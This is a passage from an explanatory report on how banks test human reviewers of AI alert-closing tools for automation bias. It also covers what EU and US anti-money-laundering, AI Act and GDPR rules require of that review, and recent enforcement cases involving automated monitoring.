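All these measures depend on someone knowing which decisions are correct. Anti-money-laundering teams seldom learn the outcome of a suspicious activity report (SAR), so a decision usually counts as correct if a senior colleague agrees with it. That is a weak standard, because experienced bank employees did poorly in the test by Ogbeide and colleagues.

A partial solution is to have several experienced investigators separately decide a case without the AI, and to use the case as a test only if they agree. The X-ray study used the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists as the right answer, although they agreed only weakly on the chosen images. Cases that experts agree on are also easier than the real queue, so a team probably catches a smaller share of AI errors in real work than in the test.

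Records can show that an AI draft gives the wrong amount, invents a relative or leaves out the account that received the money, whatever experts think of the customer. Deliberately putting such errors into drafts tests whether investigators check them against the records, but not whether they would draw the right conclusion from a correct draft.

### The cost of secret testing and staff objections

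Seeded cases could do harm if investigators acted on them as real, for example by phoning a customer who doesn't exist or filing a SAR about him. Someone outside the team has to know which cases are tests and remove them before that happens. The tests also take time away from real alerts, and they have to be repeated. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions for repeating them, and acknowledge that such testing requires people who know how to run experiments.

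Staff may reasonably see hidden tests as a trap. They might also suspect that strange but real cases are tests, which would be dangerous if they then took those cases less seriously. A bank can reduce both problems by telling staff that it seeds test cases without saying which ones they are, explaining each missed error soon afterwards, and reporting results only for the team. Using the results for pay or discipline would be hard to defend because five cases are too few to judge one person reliably. Nobody seems to have tested how financial crime investigators respond to hidden tests or to these measures.

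Workshops on overseeing an AI grader give some idea of what reviewers want. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to have a clear role, get some insight into how the AI decides, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other reviewers. A monthly meeting where investigators discuss the seeded cases they missed would provide some of that contact and probably make the tests feel less like surveillance.

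## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

European and American law rarely require a person to read an alert before a bank closes it. EU law requires human involvement in certain decisions about customers, such as closing an account. US law mostly requires a monitoring programme that works and lets the bank choose who or what reviews each alert. Neither sets a standard for how many of an AI system's mistakes a reviewer should catch.

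### Decisions that need a person under the EU's money-laundering rules

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly to banks and payment firms in every EU member state from July 10, 2027. It does not cover most online merchants, because the only traders in goods it covers are those selling things like precious metals, luxury items and cultural goods.

Article 76(5) lets firms make decisions with AI or other automated processes, but a decision needs "meaningful human intervention" if it is to:

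- enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside an ongoing relationship;
- increase or decrease the extent of the checks the firm applies to a customer.

The system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence rules. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a report to the authorities.

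Closing an alert is not on the list. If the bank does nothing else, the customer's account and the checks on it don't change, so Article 76(5) doesn't require a person to review the closure. The automatic closure that the European bank tried would therefore not break this rule. It could still conflict with Article 69, which requires firms to assess transactions against any relevant fact they know or hold. A model given only payment data can't do that if the explanation for a transaction, or the evidence against that explanation, is elsewhere in the customer's file.

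Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) isn't on the list of decisions that require meaningful human intervention either. Article 69 makes the firm's compliance officer responsible for transmitting the report but doesn't specify how closely the officer must read it. A bank that lets an AI agent draft its reports could probably comply if the officer sends them after a quick look. Closing the customer's account because of those reports does require meaningful intervention, because it ends a business relationship.

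The article doesn't define "meaningful", but it gives the purpose of the intervention as ensuring that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it can't serve that purpose. A bank that had tested its reviewers on seeded cases would have better evidence of compliance than one that had only a log of approvals, though the regulation doesn't require such tests.

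Under Article 75, banks may share AI-generated information about suspects only if the process that generated it had adequate human oversight. A bank that receives this information must assess it before acting against a customer. This should make it harder for one bank's unchecked score to lead to account closures at several others.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves alert review alone

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, which here would be the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,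 training and authority.

A bank's alert-review tool will normally not be high-risk. Annex III, which lists most high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. It doesn't list money-laundering monitoring by banks. The recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, support this reading. According to Recital 58, systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not be considered high-risk. Recital 59 takes much the same approach to systems used by the government units that receive suspicion reports, when those units analyse information as an administrative task.

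Article 14 could still apply if a bank used a tool for another purpose, such as using a fraud score to decide whether a customer should get a loan. Annex III also lists systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour. This could well include the learning-to-defer systems described earlier, which predict which analyst will be right about each case. Article 14 might then protect analysts from the system that distributes the alerts, although it does not protect the customers in those alerts.

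The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III until December 2, 2027.

The Act's duty to train staff in AI was much broader, covering every AI system, including alert-review tools. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced this duty on firms with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, so a bank would need to check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording. Even the 2024 wording did not require firms to test whether staff could catch errors, and the trial with physicians suggests that general AI training may not be enough to enable them to do so.

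### The trouble with requiring awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly object that it puts the duty on the wrong party. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where it also depends on people's motivation and how the work is organised. A software company can display a warning, but it can't extend a bank's deadlines or stop a manager from rewarding staff for closing cases quickly.

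Awareness is also a weak requirement, because the Act doesn't explain how a provider should produce it or what reviewers should do once they have it. In the experiment with recruiters in Graz, a warning made people check more but didn't significantly improve their choices. A provider could still plausibly argue that such a warning satisfies Article 14.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can enforce the duty. To prove that a reviewer was biased, an authority would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. The problem is particularly serious in money laundering cases, where there is often no independent answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. A regulator could more easily check whether a bank had tested its reviewers, but Article 14 doesn't require deployers to do this. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical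 standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give firms more specific guidance.

The Act also warns only about over-reliance, and this could encourage reviewers to reject good advice. That risk is a reason to measure under-reliance too, but it is a weak argument against warning reviewers, since the experiments described earlier found little sign of large over-corrections.

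### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to merchants as well as banks, whatever the system's risk category. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Article 76(5) of the money-laundering regulation will probably count as such a law for the decisions it covers.

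A firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no influence on the decision. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than token and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

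That judgment could affect account closures. If investigators close nearly every account with a high score, a customer could argue that the score made the decision. The bank would need to show that the investigators had really considered each case. Their rate of agreement with the model wouldn't be enough to establish whether they had, for the reasons given earlier.

The following table applies the three laws to a bank's decisions. Several of the answers are interpretations that no court has confirmed.

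| Decision | Money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert and do nothing else | No human intervention required | Does not apply | Unlikely to apply, as the customer is barely affected |
| File a SAR | Not listed, but the compliance officer must send it | Does not apply | Unclear |
| Close a customer's account | Human intervention required | Does not apply | Applies if human review is only a formality |
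| Increase or reduce checks on a customer | Human intervention required | Does not apply | Depends on the effect |
| Refuse an existing customer's payment | Apparently not listed | Does not apply | Depends on the effect |
| Assign alerts by each investigator's predicted accuracy | Does not apply | May well apply | Depends on the effect on the investigator |

The law offers the least protection against automation bias where it is most likely to go unnoticed. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a recommendation to close an alert harms no customer who could complain, so provisions that protect customers seldom apply. The law relies instead on the bank's general duty to report suspicion.

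### The US proposal of April 2026

US banks must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it meets the criteria for suspicious activity. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), these include a transaction that is unusual for the customer and for which the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". The rule doesn't explicitly require a person to examine them. But "reason to suspect" depends on the facts and not only on what an employee believed, so a low score from an AI system is a poor defence if the bank's own records contain obvious signs of laundering.

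On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a new rule for the anti-money-laundering programmes that financial institutions must run. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes four required parts: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and ongoing employee training. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate that its programme is effective. A bank would get credit for a tool that helps it find crime, which gives it a reason to measure results, but the fact sheet mentions no duty to have a person check the tool's output.

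The training requirement is just as general. FinCEN would expect training to reflect the bank's own risks and each employee's role. A bank could reasonably decide that an investigator who reviews AI recommendations needs practice with wrong ones, but it could also comply with a course that never mentions automation bias.

The proposal would require auditors to test a programme against objective criteria and not substitute their own subjective judgment for the bank's. FinCEN intends this to stop auditors and examiners from second-guessing reasonable choices. It might also discourage an auditor from reopening closed alerts on the grounds that she would have escalated them. Testing with seeded cases would fit the proposal better, because their answers are known in advance.

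If a bank had set up its programme properly, FinCEN would also generally act only against a significant or systemic failure. An investigator's occasional mistake would rarely qualify, but a model's error might, because the model can make it in thousands of alerts and reviewers who accept its recommendations will repeat it.

The rule does not appear to be final. Comments closed on June 9, 2026, and in August the accounting and advisory firm BDO (2026) reported that FinCEN had set no target date. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), published on November 30, still described FinCEN's modernisation rules as proposed. If the final rule follows the proposal, firms would have about 12 months to comply. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July. Like the others, it would concentrate on significant or systemic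 failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

The Republican representatives French Hill and Warren Davidson want FinCEN to go further. In a letter described in Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026), they urged it to let firms adopt AI throughout their programmes. They argue that criminals already use the latest tools. That is a good reason to let banks use AI, but it doesn't settle how much of the output a person should check.

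Bank regulators' guidance on model risk has also set expectations. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks that competent people who had not built a model should challenge its assumptions and results. In 2021 the banking agencies explained how these principles could apply to anti-money-laundering systems, but stressed that the principles were not binding. FinCEN said in April 2026 that it shared the industry's concerns about applying them to anti-money-laundering programmes and would work with the banking supervisors on this. Applying the guidance less strictly could reduce paperwork and make it easier for a bank to replace a bad model, but the guidance is also one of the few official texts that call for someone independent to look for a model's errors.

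In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, as long as they don't reveal the existence of a suspicious activity report (SAR). Morrison Foerster notes that this restates existing law. Still, investigators who avoided such questions for fear of breaking confidentiality now have less reason to avoid them, which should help reviewers contribute something a model can't.

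### What supervisors and industry bodies expect

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, has published the most specific warning. In a July 2025 opinion on money-laundering risks, it reported that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved the improper use of compliance technology. This shows that buying a tool doesn't guarantee compliance, but not that reviewers trusted the tools too much, because a firm can also misuse software by configuring it badly or not understanding what it covers.

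The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority must publish guidelines on signs of suspicious activity by July 10, 2027. Those guidelines may affect what reviewers look for, but Article 76 doesn't require the authority to define "meaningful human intervention". Unless it does so anyway, banks may learn what the phrase means only through disputes with customers or supervisors.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that make named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. The Financial Action Task Force said in a 2021 report on new technologies that such tools still need human input. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published principles for AI in financial crime work in 2022. The principles hold a bank responsible for decisions that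 rely on AI, even if another company built the system, and recommend training staff to use it appropriately. None of these statements sets a required catch rate or a method for testing reviewers.

### Enforcement cases about automated monitoring

No published enforcement case appears to have been based on investigators accepting wrong AI recommendations. The closest cases concern systems that kept alerts from reaching investigators, or managers who knew a system was failing.

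In May 2026, the OCC issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) quotes the OCC's finding that the bank's triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to further review. The OCC also criticised the bank's staffing, independent testing and knowledge of its customers. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order suggests that a bank needs good evidence that its auto-closures are right before it relies on them, but a high closure rate alone can't be the problem when most alerts are false.

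A much larger case followed on October 13, 2026, when the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion of that and agreed to credit the bank for a separate $750 million penalty from the OCC, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The bank admitted violations between 2018 and 2025. Treasury said the bank had failed to promptly report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions.

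Crowley and Priamursky (2026) report in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that when an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, one of the bank's systems automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. One wrong clearance could therefore let through every later match without review, although the analyst had judged only one payment and probably didn't expect to decide the rest. An AI model that learns from investigators' past closures can spread their mistakes in a similar way, although it's unclear whether the bank used AI.

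Adding reviewers at the end of the process would not have fixed the bank's monitoring, because much of the activity its system captured never reached a reviewer. According to Crowley and Priamursky, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity captured from 2019 to 2023 was never escalated for investigation. In 2024, another 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned.

Management apparently knew about some of the problems. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank's own validation reports repeatedly pointed to badly set risk weights. In 2021 the bank nevertheless lowered the weights overall in the name of "case load reduction", with a "permissible" loss of SARs. When it finally made the monitoring more sensitive, it expected to need about 750 more staff. FinCEN criticised the bank for fitting its monitoring to the staff it had, which examiners are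 supposed to discourage.

In other cases from 2026, firms also left known faults uncorrected. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Bank of America's brokerage, Merrill Lynch, $7.5 million over hundreds of missing SARs, which InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) traces to a flaw in its monitoring software. FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million. The law firm Troutman attributes much of that penalty to gaps in automated monitoring that left more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires unmonitored. An order had identified those gaps in 2018.

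The absence of a case about automation bias doesn't show that regulators would excuse it. An investigator who defers to a model still closes the alert with a written reason, so the record looks ordinary, and an examiner who finds the mistake may call it a bad investigation. Monitoring gaps, by contrast, affect thousands of transactions at once and are much easier to prove.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

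If an investigator accepts the model's recommendation to close the alert on the warehouse worker who said he sold motorcycle parts, the failure to report him is the bank's. Its records showed that he passed on 95% of every payment within an hour, so it arguably had reason to suspect him whatever the model recommended or the investigator concluded. One such case would probably not bring a penalty, but a bank that missed hundreds of similar customers would have to explain why nobody had tested the model or the people reviewing it.

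In the United States, the investigator herself is unlikely to face a penalty for an honest mistake. FinCEN can fine individuals only for wilful violations, which it says include reckless disregard and wilful blindness, so it doesn't have to prove that the person knew she was breaking the law. Trusting a plausible draft normally wouldn't count as reckless or wilfully blind, though closing hundreds of alerts unread might. Even then, her employer would probably discipline her long before a regulator got involved.

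British law is stricter with individual staff. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone working in a regulated firm commits an offence by failing to report laundering that she had reasonable grounds to suspect. She has a defence if she didn't actually know or suspect it and her employer hadn't given her the required training. Poor training can therefore give the investigator a defence, though the firm may still be liable.

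Filing too many reports is much safer for everyone at the bank than filing too few. Under Article 72 of the European Union's regulation, employees who report in good faith are not liable even if no crime took place, and US law offers similar protection. No equivalent rule protects someone who closes an alert in good faith. This encourages the defensive reporting described earlier.

A compliance officer or senior manager is at greater personal risk than an investigator because she can see patterns that an investigator can't. In 2020, FinCEN fined a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank $450,000 over the bank's money-laundering controls. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software generated, and he had received warnings that the cap was a problem. A manager who learns from a seeded test that her team misses 40% of wrong closures, and does nothing, could be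 in a similar position. This risk may make some managers reluctant to run the test, but not knowing is a weak defence if the bank could easily have found out.

The vendor generally answers to the bank, not to the bank's supervisor. It may owe the bank compensation under their contract if the software doesn't perform as promised, but the bank keeps the duty to report. Article 18 of the EU's regulation will make this explicit. It leaves a firm fully liable for work that it outsources and forbids it to hand certain tasks to a software company, including reporting suspicions and approving the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A bank can buy a model that recommends closing alerts, but the bank pays any fine if the model misses too much.
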